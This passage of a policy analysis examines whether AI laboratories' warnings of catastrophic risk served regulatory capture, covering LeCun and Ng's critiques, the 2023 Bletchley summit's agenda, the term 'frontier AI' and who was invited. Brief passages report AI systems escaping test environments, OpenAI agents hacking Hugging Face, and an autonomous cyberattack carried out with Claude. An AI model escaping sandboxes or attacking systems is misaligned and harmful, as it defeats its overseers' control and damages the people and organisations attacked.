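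The critics soon conceded that at least some of the people warning about AI risk were sincere. LeCun first joked that "at least *one* Big Tech company" was publishing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". He then added that "lying is a big word that I haven't used", according to VentureBeat, and that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried". He accused them instead of a superiority complex, of believing that it was acceptable for them to build AI but not for the populace. He also wrote, "I know that Demis, at least, is sincere", in a post collected on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Ng wrote that he didn't doubt the sincerity of many worriers either, in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in his newsletter, The Batch, the day after the interview appeared.

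These concessions weaken the charge more than the critics seemed to notice. Carpenter and Moss require that an industry intend to shift policy towards its own interest. An executive who asks for licences because he expects a disaster does not meet that test, though his firm may still profit greatly. LeCun described a mixed case, in which leaders honestly believe that only they can be trusted with the technology. That belief might produce the same rules as greed would, and the leaders would probably be harder to dissuade.

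The dispute over whether regulation would favour the firms was largely about rules that did not exist. Some rules would have hit open models hardest, but the firms were not the only ones who wanted to restrict those models. Altman had asked the Senate to spare open-source developers, while Bengio, who had no commercial laboratory to protect, argued for restricting access to powerful systems. If a ban on open release had followed, investigators would have had to separate the influence of Amodei, who warned senators about such releases in July 2023, from that of scientists who wanted the same ban but had no financial stake in it.

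The critics accepted some regulation. LeCun supported regulating finished products but objected to regulating research, "particularly with arbitrary limits on computation levels". Ng wanted regulatory duties to increase with the number of people an application reaches. He also hoped that government agencies would study the risks, and LeCun wrote that the UK's new AI Safety Institute would "hopefully bring hard data" to a speculative field.

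### What each side stood to gain

LeCun's employer, Meta, had a commercial reason to oppose limits on open-weight models. It had published the Llama models and, in The Decoder's view, may have hoped to make them a platform for other companies' products, as Google did with Android, and earn money from related services. The same article argues that LeCun was eminent enough to choose his employer and may have started the open strategy himself. LeCun said that public interest in the first Llama persuaded Meta's leaders to release Llama 2. So his views may have shaped Meta's interest as much as they were shaped by it.

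Ng said that spreading fear could bring speaking fees, donations to non-profits and, for large firms, regulations that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He did not mention that people could also gain from reassuring the public. In the same newsletter, he complained that worries about extinction were discouraging students on courses designed by Kira Learning, a company in which his firm AI Fund invests. Signatories of the Mozilla letter included a partner at the venture capital firm a16z and France's digital minister, so advocates of openness also had money and access to ministers.

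Hinton and Bengio had less at stake, since neither ran an AI laboratory that would benefit if licensing kept out its rivals. Ng's point about attention and fees could apply to them, but it applies to every prominent scientist in the dispute, including LeCun and Ng himself. If commercial interest is the test, Hinton and Bengio's testimony is preferable.

Ng's accusation doesn't fit the wider industry well. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, collected executives' statements on extinction in The Obsolete Newsletter and posted the result on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users tend to take AI risk seriously. Among leaders of the largest technology firms, he found only Musk explicitly warning of extinction. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, chose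 "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea "overhyped", and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Lovely asked why so few Big Tech leaders warned of extinction if such warnings served their companies.

That is a good answer to the claim that Big Tech as a whole invented the fear, but a weaker answer to LeCun, who named the heads of three laboratories. Nvidia sells chips to every developer, so Huang would lose customers if rules shut some of them down, and Meta would lose if rules restricted open models. Both companies therefore had a motive to dismiss the danger. In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, with LeCun present, to ask him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. Neither these companies' motives nor Altman's show whether the danger is real.

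Altman and Amodei also changed their tone as their companies grew. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying that he did not expect extinction and that "it's going to be great". One reader of Lovely's post replied that Altman seemed to have hyped the danger while it attracted money and dropped it later. Lovely largely accepted that somebody might have done so, but guessed that Altman had believed his early warnings. Either way, the change of tone counts somewhat against the entry-barrier version of the critique, because a company that wanted heavy rules to keep out competitors would have had reason to keep warning of the danger once it had a market to defend.

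### The quarrel since Bletchley

LeCun repeated the charge in November 2025, this time against Anthropic. The company had said it stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention", as quoted by Common Dreams, and blamed a group backed by the Chinese state. When Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation, LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He said these people were using "dubious studies" to get open-source models "regulated out of existence".

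Other critics shared his doubts about the evidence. The Stack, a technology news site, quoted a security consultant's complaint that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as malicious files or addresses, that would let others check for the same intruders. This was a fair objection to the report, but it is not evidence of why Anthropic wrote it. The attackers had also used Anthropic's own closed model, Claude, which makes the episode an awkward argument for closed models. Anthropic could at least claim to have detected and stopped them, which the developer of an open-weight model usually cannot do.

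Three weeks earlier, Amodei (2025) had answered a similar accusation from David Sacks in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which gave "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" as one of the company's principles. This was the nearest thing to a reply to LeCun, but it addressed Anthropic's sincerity, while his complaint was mainly about what the warnings would do to open models.

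LeCun then left Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia and Bezos's investment firm, on the bet that language models are the wrong route to intelligent machines. He kept his opinions when he changed employers, which suggests that he did not hold them because Meta paid him. But he now has a financial interest in investors doubting the kind of AI that Anthropic sells.

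*LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and that LeCun compared the measure to banning the printing press. Fear of cyberattacks had led to the restriction, which applied to the closed models of the company he accused of spreading that fear. This doesn't rule out an attempt at regulatory capture, since plans can go wrong, but it is a poor example of a successful one.

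Later that summer, all three executives LeCun named in 2023 had publicly backed outside testing of the strongest models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared their proposals. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases, as the aviation regulator can ground aircraft. Hassabis preferred a standards body funded by industry and overseen by the government, with reviews that would be voluntary at first. Altman proposed an international forum to certify countries and companies. Hassabis's proposal raises the capture concern most directly, because the firms under review would pay the reviewers. Amodei also sought tighter controls on the chips and techniques that help China build open-weight models, but did not call for a blanket ban, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

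By October 2026, LeCun was the only one of the three Turing laureates not deeply worried about AI. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents in which AI systems had escaped their test environments, including one in July when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. Blaming the sandboxes is reasonable, but the incident still weakens Ng's argument that advanced systems already know they should obey the law. LeCun also called Amodei "completely deluded".

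Faisal (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* that on 22 November LeCun wrote that Amodei had been hyping dangers ever since GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, "so that open models would be made illegal, and he would stay in control". Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban. LeCun was reacting to a video of Amodei's Senate testimony from July 2023. In it, Amodei said that a developer can monitor a closed model and cut off its users but loses all control of a model it has openly released.

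The GPT-2 episode is better evidence of error than of a plot. OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, withheld the full model in February 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Cornell researchers later asked readers how credible they found its output. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for a version half its size that OpenAI had already released. Withholding the full model probably achieved very little. But OpenAI did not yet sell a language model in 2019, and Anthropic did not exist, so Amodei had no market to protect when he first gave the warning that LeCun now calls a business strategy.

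## How catastrophic risk became the subject of the first summit

To its critics, the Bletchley summit looked like the fear campaign that LeCun and Ng had described, now with government backing. Ministers from 28 countries would spend two days on dangers that the heads of AI companies had been warning about all year. Two weeks beforehand, Jack Stilgoe, an academic who campaigns for responsible AI, complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda" and that the risks on it were "mostly imaginary" (Making Science Public, *Frontier AI*, 2023). The government's own announcements from 2023 partly show who set the agenda.

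### From Downing Street to the announcement

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed voluntary safety measures that the companies were considering and risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The executives agreed to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million in initial funding.

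This is probably the critics' best single piece of evidence. The statement mentions no smaller developer, independent scientist or campaigner at the meeting, and it listed existential threats days before the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence warning about extinction. But the statement doesn't show who raised the subject. Hinton had left Google three weeks earlier to speak about the threat, so Sunak could have heard about it from someone other than a chief executive.

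The statement is weaker evidence that the executives talked Sunak out of regulating, because his government had already set out the "deliberately" agile approach he described in it in a White Paper. The government had also announced the Taskforce's money in April, a month before the meeting.

Two weeks later Sunak announced the summit. The UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, said the summit would consider the risks of AI, "including frontier systems". It cited the previous week's warning by "dozens of leading experts" and called the three companies "the three most advanced frontier AI labs". It also included approving quotations from Hassabis and Amodei, alongside news that OpenAI and Anthropic had opened London offices and that the American software company Palantir would base its European AI work in Britain.

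Sunak had his own reasons for wanting such a summit. Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023) previewed a speech for 12 June in which he would offer Britain as the home of AI regulation and possibly of a global regulator. That ambition required a subject that other governments had not already taken, and in June 2023 catastrophic risk was one. He also wanted the companies to invest in Britain, according to *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), a commentary from the French think tank IRIS that is otherwise hostile to the agenda. A government that courts companies may defer to them without any lobbying. That would still be industry influence, but not the deliberate effort that Carpenter and Moss ask critics to prove.

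### The word "frontier"

Stilgoe also wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, asked for the source, and the exchange prompted Making Science Public to look for the phrase in newspapers and journals. The search found it in news reports from 2018, many of them Chinese. In one, China's science minister, Wan Gang, promised to train experts for "frontier AI-related science issues". The first scholarly uses came a year later, in articles by Chinese researchers about medicine and finance. In these texts "frontier" meant "advanced" and did not particularly suggest danger.

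OpenAI did not coin the term "frontier AI", and British officials were using it in June 2023, a month before the paper that people usually credit with defining it. That paper, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), changed the term's meaning. It defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety". Its examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control.

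Eight of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or the research arm of Cohere, another AI developer. A ninth had worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI, and the rest came mostly from universities and think tanks. Three of the six lead authors worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, and OpenAI also published the paper on its website. The paper carries a note that its authors did not necessarily endorse all of it and that no employer had endorsed any of it.

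*Frontier AI Regulation* argued that self-regulation was unlikely to provide enough protection, which is not what one would expect of a paper meant to help companies fend off law. It considered a supervisory authority with power to punish violations, and licences for releasing frontier models and perhaps for developing them. It also urged governments to address the risks of existing systems urgently. However, a licence to develop a model is close to what the entry-barrier version of the capture critique predicts, and one of the paper's three reasons for regulating, the difficulty of stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading, applies most strongly to open-weight models.

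The definition covered models that *could* turn out to be dangerous, though the paper said that no model then in use had reached that level. It suggested that regulators should assume the next generation of leading models might, and identify them at first by the amount of computation used in training. It excluded narrow models, even dangerous ones, on the ground that more targeted regulation would suit those better. But many of the systems that critics complain about are narrow. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, named systems for policing, job interviews and airport surveillance. If a summit adopts "frontier AI" as its scope, most of these systems drop off the agenda without anyone having to argue that they are harmless.

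On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, suggested might be "the first true A.I. lobby". The joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, dropped the July paper's reference to danger and defined frontier models as those that exceed "the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". Only organisations that developed and deployed such models could join. Taken literally, this definition excluded every model already on sale. According to Palladium's *Frontier Panic*, the Forum later settled on models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under both definitions, a company qualifies by having more capable models than others.

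The British government chose the definition based on danger. In September it renamed its team the Frontier AI Taskforce and defined the term as models with capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". The same words had appeared in a blog post of 10 July for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, by Markus Anderljung, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager, who had co-written the paper. Officials had evidently copied the definition, which is the clearest trace of outside influence on the summit's vocabulary. The three researchers did not work for AI companies, though they had developed the idea with people who did.

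On 4 September the UK government published the summit's scope and its five objectives, three of which mention frontier AI. The summit would deal with risks that the most powerful systems created or made much worse, and the government's example was easier access to information that could undermine biosecurity. The announcement does not mention extinction.

The term also appealed to people outside the companies. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" as "very helpful" for discussing the most advanced models at a given time, but warns against limiting governance to them. People who worry about AI risk evidently chose their words with policymakers in mind, as most advocates do.

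### People and money

Some critics attributed the summit's focus on catastrophic risk to the people around the Taskforce. The Citizens, a non-profit group of journalists, investigated them just before the summit and concluded that far-off risks were on the agenda because of "a combined influence of Big Tech and Effective Altruism philosophy". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI catastrophe among the world's most important problems.

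The investigation found real connections, which do not all point the same way:

| Person | Tie that The Citizens documented | What the tie leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford, Sunak's joint representative for the summit | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, an investor in start-ups; the DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman were among those who put £130 million into it | His firm makes money from start-ups, which would suffer from rules that protect large companies |
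| Paul Christiano, Taskforce researcher | Ran a team at OpenAI until 2021; advised the funder Open Philanthropy when it gave OpenAI $30 million | Whether he kept any financial interest in OpenAI |
| Yoshua Bengio, Taskforce adviser | Google gave his institute, Mila, $10 million in three grants from 2016; he gained from the sale of a start-up to ServiceNow, which supplies the British government | Why Google's money would lead him to warn about corporate power, as he did during the summit |
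| David Krueger, Taskforce researcher | Received about $2.3 million from funders close to effective altruism | Whether funders who are not AI companies were serving the interests of companies |

The Citizens raised most of its suspicions as questions, such as whether Christiano's links had helped him get the post. It produced no email, minute or draft showing that any of these people changed the agenda for a company's benefit. The timing also weakens its theory, because Sunak's office was already talking about frontier systems in June, months before the Taskforce added "frontier" to its name.

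Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* published the findings as The Citizens' work, so it does not corroborate them independently. The newspaper asked the government for a reply, but the department responsible did not answer. The Taskforce's first progress report had promised that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but the government never told the newspaper what that meant in practice, or whether Christiano still had a stake in OpenAI. Its silence is not evidence that anyone was captured, but people could reasonably expect a body that dealt with OpenAI to say publicly whether he did.

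Blaming effective altruism is also not enough to support the charge of regulatory capture. It is a movement acting on its beliefs, not an industry, so critics would need to show a link between the movement and the companies.

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published the month before the summit, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The article's only sentence about Britain says that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" the country's efforts to regulate advanced AI.

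Open Philanthropy and Moskovitz had close ties to AI companies. Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy officer, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Altman had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, a year before Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI.

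The people involved denied that money had shaped their advice. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, called the suggestion of a financial motive "misguided" and said the grant to OpenAI was for safety work and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the programme did not select fellows for their belief in long-term risks. That is a little hard to reconcile with a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though the same document welcomed "ideological diversity". Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy, which removes the motive of personal enrichment, but his causes would still have more money if Anthropic did well.

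Politico also found a private document, a kind of evidence that critics rarely have. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, circulated a plan for licences that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said that the plan was not final and that its funders could not influence its analysis.

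This shows that members of the network wanted strict rules in private, which counts against the weak-rules version of the critique, at least for them. Whether it supports the entry-barrier version depends on whom the rules would have hurt. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that only some companies could cope with licensing, which would entrench existing monopolies. Levine answered that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups that built less dangerous systems. Their disagreement is about where to set the threshold, as in the worked example of the $500 million exemption. Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the funders, was not asking for licences at the time. Its co-founder Jack Clark wrote in June 2023 that he opposed them because licensing "looks like picking winners".

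### Arguments over the narrow scope

Some critics objected to the word "frontier". Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argued that the term does harm and that people should reject it. Others had already attacked the metaphor before or soon after the summit. PoliticsHome's *AI has a racism and sexism problem*, an opinion piece, connected it with colonial expansion and complained that it presented existing threats as future ones. In Schneier on Security's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier compared AI companies with Uber and Airbnb, which ignored or exploited gaps in local taxi and hotel laws. They argued that companies that think of themselves as pioneers push at the limits of the law and hope it cannot keep up.

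That objection fits the version of the critique in which companies want weak rules, because a frontier in the American sense is a place that the law has not reached. But the July paper used the word to argue for regulation. Three American states have since written the term into statutes. California's law applies its strictest duties only to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The word may well flatter the companies, as Helfrich's allies suspect, but these laws also use it to name those they regulate most heavily.

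IRIS combined the two versions of the charge, saying that big companies wanted licences to slow down open-source competitors and wanted regulators to look at apocalyptic risks instead of the companies' "own models". The second claim is fairly weak, because the summit covered the most powerful models, which those companies made. The summit overlooked how others, including the companies' customers and many public authorities, used weaker systems.

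*UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the narrow scope. Other international forums, such as the G7's Hiroshima process and the AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), already dealt mainly with other aspects of AI or included mostly advanced economies. The British summit focused on a subject they did not cover well, and it brought in nine countries that belonged to none of them, including China, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. A two-day meeting covering everything might have repeated what the others had already agreed.

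The summit's scope was broader in practice than critics said. According to CSIS, the discussions covered misuse, unexpected capabilities, loss of human control, and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. The last of these included bias, lost jobs, disinformation and the concentration of wealth in a few companies. Delegates concluded that existing systems were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk.

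Still, Frank thought policymakers had underestimated how angry civil society groups were, many of which believed that powerful companies had co-opted AI safety. On the first day of the summit, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, politely raised their objection in a speech at the US embassy in London. If a faulty algorithm throws an old man off his healthcare plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

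The discussion of open models is more awkward for the British government. CSIS found that delegates were generally sceptical of these models, with almost all of the scepticism aimed at Meta's Llama 2. LeCun had feared this result. It is evidence that the agenda disadvantaged one of the world's largest technology companies, so "Big Tech" is a poor description of whoever gained from it.

### Do warnings of extinction crowd out present harms?

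Much of the criticism rests on the claim that the more people worry about extinction, the less they worry about harms that AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that *Nature* made this claim in a 2023 editorial, which called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. A House of Lords committee later found that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

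Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim with three online experiments on 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

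Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years and how serious they would be. The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading none. The brackets contain the adjusted *p*-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

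| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |

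If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the last three rows would be negative, but only one figure is. In May, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this result. Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not simply pick the outcomes that suited them.

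The experiments are good evidence against the claim as it concerns the public, but weaker evidence about a summit. A person rating ten harms can rate them all as serious, but a two-day meeting has a fixed number of hours. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights, made this point to Politico about Congress, which he thought would take up AI once and then stop paying attention. RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can study catastrophic and other risks at the same time. He was probably right about analysts, but legislators have much less time for each subject. Reading five headlines in one sitting is also much less exposure than a year of speeches by Nobel-calibre scientists and a prime minister.

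AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, made a related argument about the companies' interests. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter but think that talk of superintelligence attracts too much money and attention. They argue that a distant catastrophe costs a company nothing today, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. This is true of talking about the catastrophe, but the usual remedies, such as testing a model for months or holding back its release, cost a company money now. Their argument is strongest where the talk leads to no binding rules. In *Frontier AI, power and the public interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues make much the same complaint that the policies which followed the grand language of 2023 were mostly voluntary and "vastly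 out of sync" with the problem.

Not all early critics of extinction talk still dismiss looking ahead as a distraction. Seth Lazar, who had questioned the extinction statement in 2023, defended thinking in advance about powerful AI two years later in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*. He limited this defense to possibilities people can already understand reasonably well.

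### When the subject changed

The later summits provide another test, though a rough one. The Seoul declaration of May 2024 put innovation and inclusion beside safety. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, argued for opportunity over safety. Catastrophic risk was no longer the main subject there or in New Delhi, but company executives still attended.

The entry-barrier version of the critique has trouble explaining why catastrophic risk lost its place on the agenda within fifteen months, while the companies still had access to the hosts. If they had put it there to obtain strict rules against their rivals, either they could not control the agenda or they no longer wanted the subject on it. One summit on a theme that suited the companies also falls short of the repeated shift that Carpenter and Moss require for capture.

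The evidence fits the weak-rules version better, but not in the form critics usually gave it in 2023. They said that talk of extinction kept present harms from being regulated. If so, its decline should have made room for stronger commitments on bias, jobs or surveillance, but the New Delhi declaration was voluntary too. The lack of binding rules therefore did not depend on extinction being the subject. The American government had also changed by then, so the comparison cannot show what Paris or New Delhi would have agreed to under a different administration.

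Each host sets the agenda, and Sunak's successors as hosts had other ambitions, which is a simpler explanation for the changes in theme than company influence. A critic might answer that companies prefer weak rules under any theme and switched from talking about safety to talking about growth. That could be true, but then the choice of theme is not evidence of capture. To show that companies were behind the change, a critic would need something like Alstott's email, such as a record of an executive asking French or Indian officials to talk about something else.

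## Who was invited and who was left out

Each host chose the guests as well as the theme, and critics have cited the guest lists as evidence of regulatory capture since the first summit. These lists are easier to check than private conversations between executives and officials, but they are weaker evidence because whether a company attended doesn't show how much influence it had.

### The Bletchley list

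The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) list of confirmed attendees contains 120 organisations besides the British government. Of these, 46 came from academia and civil society and 40, a third of the list, came from industry. The rest were 27 governments and 7 multilateral bodies, such as the OECD and the United Nations.

The categories are loose. The academia and civil society list includes Cohere for AI, the research arm of a company on the industry list, and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi research body that the organisers counted as industry six months later in Seoul. The industry list includes EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. It also has separate entries for Google and Google DeepMind, which both had a stake in a third entry, the Frontier Model Forum.

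About three-quarters of the 46 were American or British. At least six worked mainly on severe or catastrophic risk, including the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement. The list includes no trade unions and none of the big human rights campaigns, such as Amnesty International or Liberty. Someone who campaigns against police algorithms could reasonably feel that the total of 46 overstates how well the summit represented people like them.

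Half of the 40 industry bodies were headquartered in the United States, according to *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees*, an analysis by the British technology news site UKTN. UKTN counted 34 technology companies among the 40 and classed 18 as larger, established firms. The other 16 were start-ups and growing young companies, mostly the older and bigger ones. They included Mistral, Hugging Face and Stability AI, which all published or distributed open models. If the leading laboratories wanted the summit to prepare rules against such rivals, they would have had to do so with some of those rivals present.

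UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* reports that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, attributed the limit to the size of the venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come, but he planned to admit only companies "building the most powerful models". He denied that this was an attempt to "pull up the drawbridge" and said the aim was to scrutinise companies whose systems might be dangerous.

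Clifford's explanation is sensible, but the organisers did not follow it. About 150 people came, and the industry list included Sony, Salesforce, Palantir and the trade association techUK, none of which was building the most powerful models. The organisers invited some businesses that his rule would have excluded, but no union. If the purpose was scrutiny, the companies' critics were obvious people to invite.

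### The open letter

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity". The TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. The signatories included the main American and European union confederations, Amnesty, Liberty, Privacy International, Mozilla and AI Now, according to Cantwell-Corn's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reports that Tabitha Goldstaub, a former chair of the government's AI Council, also signed.

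The signatories wrote that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" and that its involvement of civil society was "selective and limited". They also thought it dwelt too much on remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that algorithms were already getting people fired and profiling them unfairly for loans, that police forces were using discredited prediction tools, and that large companies were squeezing out small businesses and artists.

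They asked for people with a wide range of expertise, and the communities most exposed to harm, to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table", both at the summit and in the work that followed. They didn't ask Sunak to call off the meeting or pass a particular law. They argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

"Selective and limited" is a fair description of the list. Some of the organisers went further than their own letter. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group said the government had excluded "critical expert and activist voices" and let businesses set the country's agenda. But AI Now and Mozilla both signed the letter and had places at the summit. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, and the Algorithmic Justice League, an American group that campaigns against biased systems, also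 had places. Both are well-known critics, though Cantwell-Corn does not name them among the signatories.

The campaigners also held their own event, the AI and Society Forum, in London on 31 October. Abeba Birhane, an adviser to the Mozilla Foundation, said there that talk of extinction was a smokescreen that helped developers evade responsibility. Computer Weekly reported that Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digital minister, wanted unions to be more involved in later summits.

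### The government's consultation

The UK government's defence was that it had consulted far more people than it could invite. Its summary of pre-summit engagement, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), describes 24 events, most with ministers present, and contact with hundreds of individuals, businesses and other organisations. Officials ran the programme with six partners: the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute, techUK, the Founders Forum and the British Standards Institution. The first four also had places at Bletchley.

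The order of events weakens this defence. Officials invited these views after publishing the summit's five objectives in September, so people at the events could comment on an agenda the government had already chosen. By contrast, the heads of the three leading laboratories had met Sunak in May, before he announced the summit.

Officials noted that people at the events broadly agreed with the risks on the agenda and added others, including bias, disinformation and lost jobs. They also recorded a warning that complex rules and compliance costs could favour "tech giants over startups", and that Britain might become a place of "regulatory capture". The entry-barrier version of the charge was in the government's own papers the day before the summit opened. The summary doesn't identify who gave the warning, and officials cautioned that some views in it came from a single participant.

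The consultation, or the wider criticism, may have influenced the summit's agenda. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, published on 16 October, included a session on AI's effects on society. Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, thought the organisers had widened the scope late in the process, and she welcomed the change. The open letter cannot have caused it, since the letter came out two weeks after the programme.

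### Attending, speaking and changing a text

Kak attended both days. On the second, she warned government leaders and company executives that a few private actors could become still more dominant because they controlled the data, computing power, talent and capital that AI needs. In the AI Now Institute's *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she also complained that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". She wanted people who represented public interests to drive the discussion, and hoped for "a very different room" in Korea and France.

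She was harsher when speaking to a reporter. She told Perrigo (2023), for the *Time* article *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation" and that the summit in many ways reflected it. She feared that if industry set the tone, even new regulation would entrench its interests.

An organisation can be invited to a summit, and ministers can hear its view in a session, without any change to the words governments publish. Kak alleged complete capture in a room where she had just attacked the industry to its face, and she doubted that she had affected the text. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the non-profit REAL ML, described the same gap between attending and having influence when she told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room".

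Forty companies and their associates were on the guest list, but this alone doesn't show that they changed the wording of the Bletchley Declaration. The British government released the declaration at the start of the first day, so the discussions afterwards could not have altered it. If companies influenced it, they did so while officials were drafting it, and the guest list doesn't show whether they did.

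The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises eight roundtables from the first day. No company chaired any of them. Four had chairs from governments and four had chairs from universities, research bodies or non-profits, including Marietje Schaake of Stanford and a scientist from the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

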